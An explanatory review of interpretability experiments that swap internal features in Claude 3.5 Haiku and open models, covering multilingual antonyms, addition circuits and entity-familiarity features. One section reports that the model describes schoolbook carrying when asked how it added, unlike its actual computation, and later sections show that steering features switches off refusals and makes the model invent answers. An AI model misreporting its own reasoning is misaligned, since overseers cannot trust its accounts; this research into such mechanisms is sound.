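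The three attribution graphs have much the same layout. Multilingual features for smallness and for antonyms activate a multilingual group of "say large" features. Another set of features tracks the language. In the French graph, some of these respond to an opening quotation mark in a French text and others to the beginning of a French document. Both kinds activate features for saying "large" in French.

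Lindsey and colleagues therefore divide the computation into an operation (finding the opposite), an operand ("small") and a language:

answer = word(operation(operand), language)

If the model represents the operation, operand and language separately, researchers should be able to replace any one without changing the other two. Changing the operation from antonym to synonym in the French prompt should produce a French synonym of "petit", and changing the operand to "hot" should produce the French for "cold". If each language had its own circuit, features taken from an English prompt should have little useful effect in a Chinese one.

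In the table, the first strength applies to the features taken out and the second to those put in.

| Part swapped | Strengths | English prompt | French prompt | Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation: antonym to synonym | −5, +6 | little | minuscule | word for "tiny" |
| Operand: small to hot | −0.5, +1.5 | cold | froid | word for "cold" |
| Language | −5, +6 | Chinese word for "big" | big | grand |

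For the French answers "minuscule" and "froid", the model's next tokens were only "min" and "f", and the researchers added the remaining letters in brackets.

### Synonyms in place of opposites

The antonym features are active in the middle layers at the final position, just before the model gives its answer. Lindsey and colleagues found a similar group of synonym features at the same depth on the English prompt 'A synonym of "small" is "'. They suppressed the antonym features in each language's prompt and injected the synonym features at 6 times their activation on that English prompt.

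The answers were new words for smallness in the language of the prompt, whereas a model that had merely lost the antonym step might have repeated the operand, answering "small" or "petit". The antonym and synonym features are also not simply opposite directions. The vectors that determine when they activate have positive inner products for every pair, and the inner products of the vectors they write to the model are never more than slightly negative. Pushing the antonym features below zero is therefore not the same as injecting the synonym features.

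The "say large" features, both multilingual and language-specific, fell to between 0 and 20 per cent of normal. Features for the operand, the word "opposite" and the quotation mark stayed at 100 per cent, but that is not evidence that the graph is correct, because they sit at earlier positions or in earlier layers, which a change in the middle layers at the final position cannot affect.

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that a strength of 6 is far from natural. They also report that the intervention began to work at about 4 times the reference activation in all three languages. This similarity is arguably better evidence of sharing between languages than the answers themselves. If English synonym features fitted the Chinese circuit poorly, the Chinese prompt should have needed a higher strength, much as China and British Columbia needed a higher strength than California in the capital question.

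The researchers never suppressed the antonym features alone, so it is unclear how much the synonym features contributed, especially because the full French graph includes a "predict size" group that the simplified diagram omits. With that group still active and "say large" suppressed, the model might favour another size word anyway. The result would be more convincing if suppression alone produced something other than a synonym.

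### Heat in place of size

For the second swap, Lindsey and colleagues replaced features at the operand, "small". In the early layers, many features seem to respond just to the word "small", while others represent its connection with size. The researchers chose the size features because they had the most influence on the answer, and replaced them with heat features from the English prompt with "hot" in place of "small".

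The model answered with a word for "cold" in all three languages. The "say large" groups fell to 12 per cent of normal or less, while the antonym, "opposite" and quotation-mark features stayed between 99 and 110 per cent. The antonym features come after the operand and could have changed, so their stability is more informative than that of the unchanged features in the first swap.

This swap also needed much milder strengths, with the size features at −0.5 and the heat features at 1.5, presumably relative to their activation on the "hot" prompt. This is probably because the researchers intervened early, at the source of the information, so the later layers could process the new operand from the beginning, almost as if the prompt contained a different word. For the same reason, the swap provides less evidence about the later steps than a change further along the circuit would. It is mainly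 useful for showing that heat features from an English sentence worked at the "petit" position and in the Chinese prompt.

The choice of "hot" makes it harder to tell whether the model applied the antonym operation to the new operand. "Cold" is the opposite of "hot", but it is also one of the words most closely associated with it, so the model could produce it by association alone. Lindsey and colleagues changed only one part at a time. A stricter test of the three-part account would inject the synonym and heat features together. If the account is right, the model should then answer with a word such as "warm".

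### A new language for the same answer

The third swap replaced the features that track the language. These are in the first few layers at the final position and include the quotation-mark and beginning-of-document features. The researchers changed English to Chinese, Chinese to French and French to English. They presumably took the new features from the corresponding prompt in each language, although they do not say which activation the strength of 6 is relative to.

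The model gave the word for "big" in the new language each time. Judging by the plotted activations, the "say large" group for the original language fell to between 18 and 39 per cent of normal. The antonym and multilingual "say large" groups stayed at 105 to 119 per cent in two of the runs, but fell to 65 and 76 per cent in the other. The language swap therefore preserved the answer's meaning, but in one run it also weakened the features that were supposed to be independent of language.

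Switching from French to English is the easiest of the three changes because English seems to be the model's default output language. The multilingual "say large" features often have a stronger direct effect on "large" and "big" than on the equivalent words in other languages. Output in those languages depends more on features for saying a particular word in a particular language.

The quotation-mark features for English act more indirectly. Their direct effect on saying "large" in English is weak and mixed, and they promote the word mainly by suppressing features that would otherwise suppress it. One of these suppressed features promotes "large" in Romance languages such as French while making the English "large" less likely.

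Suppressing the French features alone could therefore have produced an English answer, much as "Sacramento" was already a likely default in the California swap. The changes to Chinese and French don't have this problem, since neither language is the default.

### How much of the circuit is shared

Lindsey and colleagues count 27 features in the multilingual groups. Twenty of them are active on all three prompts, but only 10 appear in all three pruned graphs. The count of 20 measures whether the model represents the same thing in each language. The count of 10 is closer to what people usually mean by a shared circuit, because it includes only features with enough influence on the answer to survive pruning in all three graphs.

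Pruning may explain some of the gap. A feature just above the cut-off in French and just below it in Chinese would appear only in the French graph, even if its role was nearly the same in both. Still, the counts don't support the idea that the model runs an identical circuit and changes only the language of the output. Lindsey and colleagues note that the influential features vary quite a bit between prompts.

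The swaps show that the model can use operation and operand features from English prompts when processing French and Chinese, and that these features have the expected meaning there. They can't show that the model normally relies on those features to the same extent in all three languages, because a feature with little natural influence in Chinese could still have a large effect at 6 times the reference activation.

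Three other translated prompts, about the colour of aubergines, the capital of Peru and the chemical symbol for gold, suggest that the amount of sharing between languages varies a good deal. For each prompt and language, Lindsey and colleagues calculated how much of the graph's influence passed through a chosen set of features active in every language. These features made up only 0.8 to 2.6 per cent of the nodes but carried between 10 and 58 per cent of the paths.

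A broader comparison used paragraphs on many topics and their translations. For each layer, the researchers divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. Translations shared more features in the middle layers than near the beginning or end, which fits a model that uses language-specific features for input and output but shared features for much of the processing in between. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more overlap than a smaller 18-layer model, especially for English–Chinese and French–Chinese pairs. These results support shared representation well beyond one pair of adjectives, but they don't test what the features do.

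Research on grammar has produced similar evidence. In a 2025 conference paper, Zhang, Yu and colleagues compared how multilingual and monolingual models handle English and Chinese. They found evidence that models use the same circuit in both languages for a grammatical process the languages share.

### An attention step missing from the graph

The graph for "small" leaves out the most important step, which is how the antonym features make the model turn "small" into "large". This interaction seems to run mainly through attention. Lindsey and colleagues draw it as a dotted line and call it a kind of "counterexample" to their present method.

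An attention head determines where to attend by comparing a query from one position with keys from earlier positions. It then copies information from the positions it attends to, often transforming it. The antonym features seem to change the query at the final position, and therefore where the heads attend. The attribution graph does not show this effect because it treats the attention pattern as fixed.

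Attention heads may supply the opposite themselves. The post *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* identifies heads that map "hot" to "cold" and "north" to "south" in models of various sizes and designs. If Claude 3.5 Haiku has such heads, the antonym features would only have to direct them to the operand.

A swap can succeed despite the gap because the researchers use the graph only to choose the features, then intervene in the original model, which still has its attention layers. The output of those features is available to every later component, including those the graph cannot describe. If the attention patterns are free to change, replacing antonym features with synonym features can change where the attention heads attend and alter the answer, even if the graph has no arrow between the two groups.

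The synonym features may not have changed the answer by redirecting attention heads. The researchers used constrained patching, which holds attention fixed as Ameisen and colleagues describe it. If attention was fixed here, the features must have affected the answer another way, such as by activating the "say small" features through the later MLP layers. Strengths of −5 and 6 could have helped by turning weak direct connections into a large combined effect.

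On the first account, the swap made use of the missing step, while on the second it bypassed that step and therefore needed a high strength. Under either account, the changed answer is evidence that the antonym and synonym features carry the operation, but only under the first is it evidence about how they normally do so. Repeating the swap at a lower strength, once with the attention patterns fixed and once with them free, would help separate the two accounts.

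*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a later method that can make such a step visible. It explains attention patterns in terms of the features that interact to produce them and adds this information to attribution graphs. When Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues published their joint account of replications, nobody had reproduced the method on an open model. Their account includes an ordinary graph for the French antonym prompt in Gemma-2-2B but doesn't report a swap on it.

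### Turning off Spanish in Gemma-2-2B

Hanna and colleagues tested language features in Gemma-2-2B with the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays"). The graph, drawn with per-layer transcoders, has separate groups of features for basketball and Spanish. The researchers set the Spanish features to −2 times their original value at every position except the start-of-text marker, and kept doing so while the model wrote a continuation. They didn't inject features for another language.

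Without the intervention, the model continued with "baloncesto en la NBA" ("basketball in the NBA"). With it, the model continued with "basket for the Boston Celtics". The language changed and the sport stayed the same, as Hanna and colleagues expected. The model switched to English although nothing directed it to, which also fits the idea of English as a default.

The output preserved the rest of the meaning less well. Jordan never played for the Celtics, and "basket" is not the normal English name for the sport, though it is an informal one in Spanish. The researchers sampled only one continuation in each condition, so the error could be due to chance in sampling or to a small model's limited knowledge. But this example can't establish that the intervention changes only the language.

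The selected group is also less specific than its short name suggests. Its full label on the public graph is "Spanish / non-English text", so suppressing it would probably favour English. Its 13 features are all in layers 17 to 25 of the 26-layer Gemma model. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers changed language features in the first few layers, so the Gemma experiment tests a later part of the process.

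### Language swaps in purpose-built multilingual models

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, a more systematic study, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained both the models and their transcoders, using English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They built 12-layer models with about 178 million parameters and 4-layer models with about 69 million, varying the share of English in the training text from 20 to 90 per cent. They also trained a 12-layer model without any English and included Llama-3.2-1B for comparison.

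To measure how multilingual a feature is, they calculated the share *p* of its active text sequences that came from each language, and then the entropy of those shares:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

The scaled score runs from 0 to 1. A feature active only on French text scores 0, one active equally often in all five languages scores 1, and one split evenly between two languages scores about 0.43. In the 12-layer models, the average score was highest in the middle layers, whatever the share of English in the training data. The model trained without English also peaked there, at layers 5 and 6.

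The shared features in these models therefore can't be English representations that the models reuse for other languages. Harrasse and colleagues go further and call the shared space a fundamental architectural property. That is a broad conclusion to draw from such small models, particularly as the 4-layer ones lacked the pattern.

To swap languages, Harrasse and colleagues set late-layer features for one language to zero and added those for another at the values they had on a translated prompt. This intervention is far milder than the −5 and +6 used in the Claude experiment. The published example uses a sentence about the four seasons, in English, French and German, in the model trained on 20 per cent English.

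At these settings, the target-language word rose substantially in the model's ranking of possible next words, but it usually did not become the top answer without changes to more features or a search over strengths. Harrasse and colleagues give no success rate, so it is hard to say how close the swaps came. The result supports a causal role for the late-layer features but suggests that they carry only part of the information about which language to use. The test covers only the next word, so it can't show whether the model would go on writing fluently in the new language or keep the same meaning.

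Later descriptions overstate this result. The paper's conclusion describes these interventions as "reliably" shifting the output language. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), apparently describing the same work, adds that they can do so "regardless of the language of the input prompt". Although the interventions produced a rise in rank, they usually needed further adjustment to change the answer.

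Harrasse and colleagues also found early features for the output language, like those in Claude 3.5 Haiku, on prompts with quotation marks, such as 'The opposite of "men" is "'. They did not find these features consistently on other prompts. The early-layer swap in Claude may therefore depend on the opening quotation mark at the end of each prompt, and might not work on an ordinary sentence.

The study makes one useful observation about English as a default, which is that the dominant language in a model has fewer features active on a large share of its tokens, as one would expect if the model needs no special signal to produce it. The researchers also report that 77 per cent of the features specific to other languages overlap with English ones at the lowest share of English, rising to 84 per cent at the highest. This finding is doubtful because they count a feature as specific to a language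 if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. A feature could meet this condition for two languages only if its sequences were split exactly in half, so overlaps this large can't come from this definition.

### Antonyms that fail outside English

The same study examined failures on the antonym task. Given the prompt about "men", the models often failed to produce the word for "women" in the smaller languages. Harrasse and colleagues attribute this to competition between a group of features for men and women together, which leads to the correct answer, and a group for "men" alone, which leads the model to copy the word from the prompt. In Arabic, the first group was missing from the graph for the model trained on 90 per cent English text but appeared in the models trained on more balanced text.

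They tested this by adding the first group's directions to the model's internal state and subtracting the second's. They could restore the correct answer in every failed example they examined. However, they searched over coefficients from 1 to 30 for the first group and from −30 to −1 for the second, and kept the values that worked best. These coefficients multiply the feature directions themselves rather than a measured activation, so they aren't comparable with the 6 in the Claude experiment.

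The experiment tries to correct the model's output to a known answer, and it has no control with unrelated features. Because the search was so wide, a group of features that merely promoted the word "women" could also have succeeded. The group for men and women tends to be weak or absent where the model fails, which is more interesting evidence. This fits the Claude finding that languages can share the parts of a circuit but use them to different degrees.

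## Digits swapped in addition

Swaps in addition problems should produce one number that anyone can calculate, whereas several words would have counted as correct in the antonym swaps. Lindsey and colleagues replaced a feature for adding 6 and 9 in Claude 3.5 Haiku with one for adding 9 and 9, and the model's prediction of a year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the model computes the last digit of a sum in a separate step. There is less support for the rest of the claimed circuit, in which a rough estimate of the sum supplies the other digits. The most relevant experiments in open models suggest that the work is divided somewhat differently.

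### Two paths to 95

Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which the model completes with 95. In the simplified graph, one path estimates the sum. Features for adding a number near 57 activate a lookup-table feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The other path computes only the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 9 activate a lookup-table feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and this activates features for sums ending in 5.

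The two results then combine to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The next closest, 85, is seven away. The estimate can be rough, because anything from 91 to 99 would lead to 95. The model also doesn't need to carry a 1 into the tens column as people do on paper, because the estimate already reflects the full size of both numbers. This two-path account is a simplification, since the fuller diagram has a third path of medium precision.

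When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method, including the carried 1. The graph for that longer prompt contained the same kinds of addition features as the graph for the short prompt. The researchers conclude that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training data, separately from learning to add.

The lookup-table features fill a gap that simpler features can't. Suppose each operand makes its own contribution to a feature's input, so that the input for *a* + *b* is *f*(*a*, *b*) = *g*(*a*) + *h*(*b*). Then

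*f*(1, 4) + *f*(2, 3) = *f*(1, 3) + *f*(2, 4)

A feature that is active whenever its input is positive can't represent "the sum is 5", because if it responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model therefore needs at least one intermediate step between the operands and their sum, and Ameisen and colleagues identify the lookup-table features as that step.

### Labelling features with 10,000 sums

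To label these features, the researchers ran all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99. They recorded each feature's activation on the equals sign and plotted it on a grid with one operand along each axis. They call this an operand plot.

The shape of the pattern shows what the feature responds to. If only one operand matters, the plot has a horizontal or vertical stripe. If the sum matters, it has a diagonal line, because all pairs with the same sum lie on a diagonal. A feature for a pair of last digits produces a grid of points ten apart, while a feature for two approximate sizes produces a single patch.

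These labels are better supported than most in circuit tracing because an operand plot covers every case in its range, whereas most labels rest on a sample of texts. However, the researchers still did the grouping and assigned these labels by hand, and the plot doesn't show what a feature does in other kinds of text.

### Suppressing parts of the circuit

For 36+59, Ameisen and colleagues report only inhibitions, which remove a concept without substituting another. They set one supernode at a time to −1 times its original activation and held the attention patterns fixed.

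| Features suppressed | Effect on the model |
|---|---|
| Number ending in 6 | Answers 98; last-digit path suppressed, size path mostly intact |
| Number ending in 9 | Answers 91; last-digit path suppressed, size path mostly intact |
| Number near 30, or number near 59 | Size path suppressed, last-digit path intact |
| Lookup for 6 and 9 | Answers spread over a range of 5 |
| Sum ending in 95 | Answers spread over a wider range |

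The contrast between the operand features is good evidence that the two paths are at least partly separate. Constrained patching guarantees that the nearest effects agree with the graph, but an inaccurate graph could still have failed to predict the more distant ones. The spread of answers after suppressing the lookup feature also makes sense, because without a last digit, an estimate can only narrow the answer to a group of neighbouring numbers.

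The answer 98 looks like an accidental swap because it ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does, as if the model had used the remaining 9 twice. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues sensibly warn against reading much into such coincidences.

They also don't discuss a problem with 98. If the size path pointed to 92, the best answer ending in 8 would be 88, because it is four away and 98 is six away. They say other magnitude signals preserved the tens digit. Elsewhere, they mention features for sums that begin with particular digits, such as 9, and these would explain the result better than an estimate of 92. The size path may therefore represent the leading digit as well as a rough quantity.

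### From 1995 to 1998

The published swap comes from text with no explicit sum. Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the lookup feature for 6 and 9 was active in many such passages. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where the model had to predict that a period starting at minute 6 and lasting 38 or 39 minutes ended at minute 45. It was also active in academic citations, including one to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, published in 1995.

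*Polymer* published its first volume in 1960, so the year of publication is 1959 plus the volume number, which for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. The citation doesn't mention 1959, so the model has to supply it from stored information about the journal. The attribution graph combines five features that also appear in plain addition with two groups of features about journals, one for those founded around 1960 and the other for those founded in years ending in 0.

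The researchers replaced the lookup feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9. The expected change is simple to calculate:

- Before: 6 + 9 = 15, which ends in 5, so the year is 1995.
- After: 9 + 9 = 18, which ends in 8, so the year should be 1998.

The other digits of the year should stay the same because the swap leaves the features for the approximate volume number and founding date in place. Those features still point to the 1990s, and the model did predict 1998.

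A lookup feature could affect the prediction directly, by raising the score of numbers with the right last digit, or indirectly, by activating sum features that raise it. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the original lookup feature, its direct effect was weak, but its indirect effect through the sum and output features was strong enough to change the answer. This supports the order of steps in the graph. It also makes it less likely that the swap worked just because the new feature directly promotes numbers ending in 8, although they report this comparison only for the suppression.

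The swap does not test the lookup. A feature for 9 and 9 already implies a last digit of 8, so the model no longer had to add the last digits. In this respect, the experiment is closer to injecting "green" into a poem than to injecting California. A stricter test would replace the features for a number ending in 6 with those for a number ending in 9, then check whether the model activated the right lookup feature on its own.

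The result also doesn't show that the decade comes from a separate path. Volume 39 of *Polymer* corresponds to 1998, so the answer would be the same if the injection had made the model treat the whole volume number as 39. Injecting the lookup feature for 0 and 9 would distinguish the two explanations. The model would answer 1989 if it treated the volume number as 30, but 1999 if only the last digit of 1995 changed.

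The right digit is also easier to get by chance than the right state capital. A disturbance that replaced the 5 with another digit at random would produce an 8 one time in nine. The text of the paper doesn't give an intervention strength for this swap, a matched random control or a success rate over other citations. If the swap also worked with several other pairs of digits, chance would be an implausible explanation.

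The same paper has a promising prompt for a more demanding test. To complete "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, the model must use 9 as an intermediate result rather than the answer. In the graph, features for the type of expression appear to help it do so. If researchers replaced the 4 + 5 features with those for 4 + 6, the model should answer 30. Like California in the capital question, the new features would supply an intermediate result, not the answer.

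### Transcoder studies without swaps

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* looked at a simpler numerical task. The company trained a CLT on GPT-2 Small, an early open model, and traced the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which should continue with a number above 11. Some of the influential features favoured larger numbers. Others favoured even numbers or multiples of 5, which is reminiscent of the last-digit features in Claude.

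However, Goodfire measured only how strongly each feature promoted each possible year. The study reports no interventions, so it can't confirm that the model uses separate paths. The task also doesn't involve adding two numbers.

Other studies of addition intervene on neurons instead of transcoder features, but they may be testing some of the same units. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 open transcoders and found that many features closely match a single MLP neuron. Such features make up about a third of those active at a given time in the second half of Llama 3.1 8B, and around half in most of the other models.

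### Numbers as positions on dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. In three open models, they found that a number's representation has a part that grows steadily with its size and several parts that repeat, like the hands of dials. The dials complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call the combined shape a helix and write it as

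helix(*a*) = *C* · [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*), …], for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

where *C* is a matrix fitted to the model's internal states. On the 10 dial, 36 is six tenths of the way round and 59 is nine tenths. Adding the two turns gives 1.5, which leaves the hand halfway round, at 5. On the 100 dial, 0.36 and 0.59 of a turn add up to 0.95, or 95. The proposed method, known as the Clock algorithm, does this on all the dials and combines the results.

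The researchers tested the representation in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. While the model processed one sum, they replaced its internal state at the first number with the fitted helix for a different number. At the best layer, this raised the score of the new correct answer by an average of 7.21 over 100 pairs of prompts. Copying the whole state from the other prompt raised it by 8.34, so the helix captures most of what the model uses. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no comparable effect.

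This is a proper operand swap, tested on more prompts than the *Polymer* one. But it measures how much the score of the whole answer rose, not whether one digit changed while the others stayed the same. Kantamneni and Tegmark also couldn't isolate how the model combines the helices for two numbers into one for their sum, and their evidence for the sum's helix is weaker in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

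The helix is compatible with the circuit in Claude, since the 10 dial gives a last digit and the 100 dial gives a size. Ameisen and colleagues describe their features as high- and low-precision versions of the same method. They add that features for numbers beginning with a particular digit don't fit a dial description, so at least one of the two accounts is incomplete.

### Single digits exchanged in Llama and OLMo

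The closest test of separate paths comes from Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*. They looked for neurons that distinguish between sums in the units, tens or hundreds column, then replaced one group's activations with those from another sum. In their main example, the model is working on 347 + 231 = 578 and receives the units neurons' activations from 261 + 512 = 773. The model answers 573, as expected if those neurons control only the last digit.

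The researchers repeated this on 200 pairs of additions for each column. None of the additions involved a carry, and the two in each pair had the same first operand. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the answer changed to exactly the predicted number.

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51 | 33 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 24 | 15 | 33.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44 | 54 | 51.5 |

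These models represent a three-digit number as one token, so they have to produce all three digits at once. The fact that one digit can change alone is therefore informative. The method also uses activations at the values they had on a real prompt, without the amplification that most feature swaps need.

The neuron groups are very large, though. In Llama 3 8B, about 60 per cent of the neurons in an average layer belong to one of them, so the experiment does not isolate a compact circuit like the one drawn for Claude. Baeumel and colleagues also tried seven cut-offs for choosing the neurons and report the best for each group, which somewhat inflates the success rates.

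Some swaps also affected the wrong column. The units swap in Llama 3 8B raised the probability of the predicted answer by 31 percentage points, but it also added 11 points to the answer that took both its tens and units digits from the other sum. In OLMo, the same swap added 11 points to an answer in which only the hundreds digit had changed.

### Rough size or separate digits

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that models add digit by digit, with a group of neurons for each column. Their swap of the units digit supports the last-digit path found in Claude. The two accounts differ on the remaining digits, which the Claude circuit gets from an estimate of the sum's size.

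The hundreds results don't show whether the neurons represent digits or rough size, because a neuron that is active for results between 900 and 999 could represent either a leading digit of 9 or a rough size. The tens results are better evidence for digits, because a rough estimate would not obviously allow the tens digit to change while the hundreds digit stayed the same. However, the success rates for tens were the lowest in both Llama models, and a path of medium precision might produce some of the same changes.

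The researchers also tested whether swapping units activations transfers a carry. They took the activations of the units neurons from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, and put them into 347 + 231 = 578. The answer should be 572 if these neurons affect only their own column, and 582 if they also pass on the carry. Across 200 such pairs, answers without the carry gained the most probability.

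In this example, an estimate centred on 578 would also favour 582, which is four away, over 572, which is six away. The overall result therefore leans towards separate digits, but it isn't decisive, because a rough estimate and separate columns give the same answer wherever the new last digit is less than five below the old one.

Carries are also hard to isolate. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of locating steps inside models, includes an attempt to swap the carry in a Llama model. It reports an apparent carry signal in the middle layers but attributes the signal to the tens digit of the answer, which always changed with the carry in the prompts used.

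The results from the open models therefore support a separate treatment of the last digit more clearly than a rough estimate for the rest. These models may also divide the calculation differently from Claude 3.5 Haiku, particularly on three-digit sums without carries. A swap on the size path in Claude would test the rough estimate more directly. If the circuit is correct as drawn, replacing the features for a sum near 92 with those for a sum near 82, while leaving the last-digit features alone, should change the answer to 36 + 59 from 95 to 85.

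## Known-person features switched on for an unknown person

Michael Batkin is an invented person. When a user asks which sport he plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku replies with an apology that it can't find a definitive record of him. Lindsey and colleagues made the model name a sport anyway by switching on features that are normally active when it recognises a person or has an answer. However, switching on features for unfamiliar names did not make it refuse a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan. These experiments are close to swaps but not full ones, because they transfer features from one prompt to another without always suppressing a counterpart. They are good evidence that recognising a name can switch off a refusal, but they leave much of the mechanism unexplained.

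### A refusal that is on by default

When given only the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", outside a dialogue format, the model continues with "Pickleball". Training to continue text encourages a guess here, because the name of a sport usually follows such a phrase. Later training discourages guessing when the model answers as an assistant, and Lindsey and colleagues looked for the circuit that prevents such guesses.

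In the graph for the first token of the apology, features related to sports promote the name of a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. These "can't answer" features are active when the assistant questions a user's premise or admits that it lacks information. Their main input comes from features that are active in almost any dialogue between a user and the assistant, which suggests that refusal is the default. A group of "unfamiliar name" features strengthens the refusal. This group takes its input from the tokens of the name and from a general feature for first names, so it may also be active by default, for any name, unless something suppresses it.

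In the graph for the same question about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These inhibit the "can't answer" features, which are either inactive or weaker than on the Batkin prompt. If this circuit is correct, activating the known-entity and known-answer features for Batkin should produce an answer, inhibiting them for Jordan should make the model refuse, and activating the unfamiliar-name features for Jordan should push the model towards refusing.

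### Batkin, Jordan and the missing refusal

The first prediction held. With the known-entity and known-answer features active, the model named a seemingly random sport for Batkin, in one case chess. If these features carried facts about Jordan, the model should have answered "basketball", so they seem to affect whether the model answers rather than which answer it gives.

However, this prediction was easier to meet than a state swap's, since any sport counted as a success. The sports features were already active and the question asked for one word, so a disturbance that only weakened the apology might also have left a sport as the most likely answer. The study doesn't report a matched random control that would rule this out.

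The second prediction held only in part. When the researchers inhibited the known-answer features for Jordan, the model sometimes answered with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". These could be attempts to decline within the one-word limit, but the model had ignored that limit when it apologised about Batkin. Features specific to Jordan were presumably still promoting "basketball", which may be why the model did not fully refuse.

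The third prediction failed. Lindsey and colleagues write that activating the unfamiliar-name features was "apparently not sufficient" to make the model refuse the Jordan question. This need not contradict the circuit, as a toy calculation with invented numbers shows. If the "can't answer" features receive 4 units from the dialogue format, 2 from unfamiliar-name features and −8 from known-entity features, and the model refuses only when the total is positive, then the total is −2 and the model does not refuse.

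| Prompt and intervention | Total input | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin, unchanged | 4 + 2 = 6 | Refuses |
| Batkin, known-entity features added | 4 + 2 − 8 = −2 | Answers |
| Jordan, unchanged | 4 − 8 = −4 | Answers |
| Jordan, unfamiliar-name features added | 4 + 2 − 8 = −2 | Answers |

With these numbers, the known-entity features can override the default, but the unfamiliar-name features can't restore it while the known-entity features are still active. The arrows are all correct, and the failure comes from their relative sizes. This explanation is less convincing at higher strengths, though, because at five times their normal strength the unfamiliar-name features would contribute 10 units and the toy model would refuse. Lindsey and colleagues don't state the strength of the failed test, but they say their interventions generally needed strengths quite high relative to the activations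 on the original prompts. They conclude that the features and connections they found give only a partial explanation, which seems right.

A full swap would be more informative. The researchers could suppress the known-entity features for Jordan and inject the unfamiliar-name features in the same run. If the unfamiliar-name features matter, the model should apologise more often than it does with suppression alone.

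### A real researcher and a wrong paper

Lindsey and colleagues then used the same features on a different kind of question. When asked to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the study, the model said it could not do so with confidence. Two features for unfamiliar names and the "can't answer" group were active, while the known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were inactive. Activating the known-answer features suppressed both of the other groups and made the model invent an answer. Stronger activation increased the effect.

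When asked the same question about Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers inhibited these features substantially, the unfamiliar-name and "can't answer" features became more active, and the model eventually refused to answer.

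This is the most convincing of the four cases. The researchers had identified the features on a question about sport, and those features helped explain a mistake about academic papers. The intervention also turned down features that the prompt had activated, and it produced a coherent refusal, which general damage to the model would be unlikely to do. The proposed explanation is that the model recognised Karpathy's name, which switched off the refusal, although it had no reliable memory of his papers. But since these features were only weakly active, the strong inhibition must have pushed them well below zero, so the result doesn't show that their normal activation caused the mistake.

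### The opposite asymmetry in Gemma 2

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found similar features in two families of open models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal state into features instead of reproducing the output of its MLP layers. Some features were active almost only on entities the model could recall facts about, and others almost only on entities it could not recall facts about. One of the unknown-entity features is active on "Michael Joordan" but not on the correct spelling. The same features distinguished known from unknown basketball players, films, songs and cities.

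The researchers tested the known-entity and unknown-entity features in the chat version of Gemma-2-2B with 100 questions about unfamiliar entities. Adding the unknown-entity feature raised the refusal rate to almost 100 per cent, and in one example it made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-entity feature lowered the rate only slightly, but it made the model invent facts about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. In Claude, by contrast, the features for known people had the clearer effect, and those for unfamiliar names failed.

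The strength of the intervention may account for much of the Gemma result. Ferrando and colleagues added a vector about twice as long as the model's internal state, from the last token of the name to the end of the prompt. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated this on 400 questions about unfamiliar entities, and the model declined to answer 79 per cent of them, up from 33 per cent. Under the original scoring rule, which searches for stock phrases, the 79 per cent would have been 92.

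Che and Li then set the unknown-entity feature to chosen values at only the last token of the name. Setting it to the 95th percentile of its normal range raised the refusal rate from 37.0 to 38.5 per cent, a change too small to distinguish from zero. The published intervention reaches a value nearly four times the highest they observed on unaltered prompts, and setting the feature to that value raised the refusal rate to 49 per cent. The feature can therefore change the model's behaviour, but there is little sign that it does so at its normal activations.

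### Exchanging familiarity at natural values

Che and Li also ran a true exchange, which the Claude study lacks. They paired questions about known and unfamiliar entities, then set a feature in each prompt to its value in the other. They did the same with a broader measure of familiarity, the difference between the model's average internal states for known and unfamiliar entities. Before any exchange, Gemma-2-2B declined 41 more of the 148 unfamiliar questions than of the known ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was 179 out of 400. The table shows what percentage of this difference each exchange transferred.

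| What they exchanged | Known entity made to look unfamiliar | Unfamiliar entity made to look known |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma | 12 | 7 |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma | 5 | 20 |
| Average difference, Gemma | 27 | 61 |
| Average difference, Llama | 89 | 7 |

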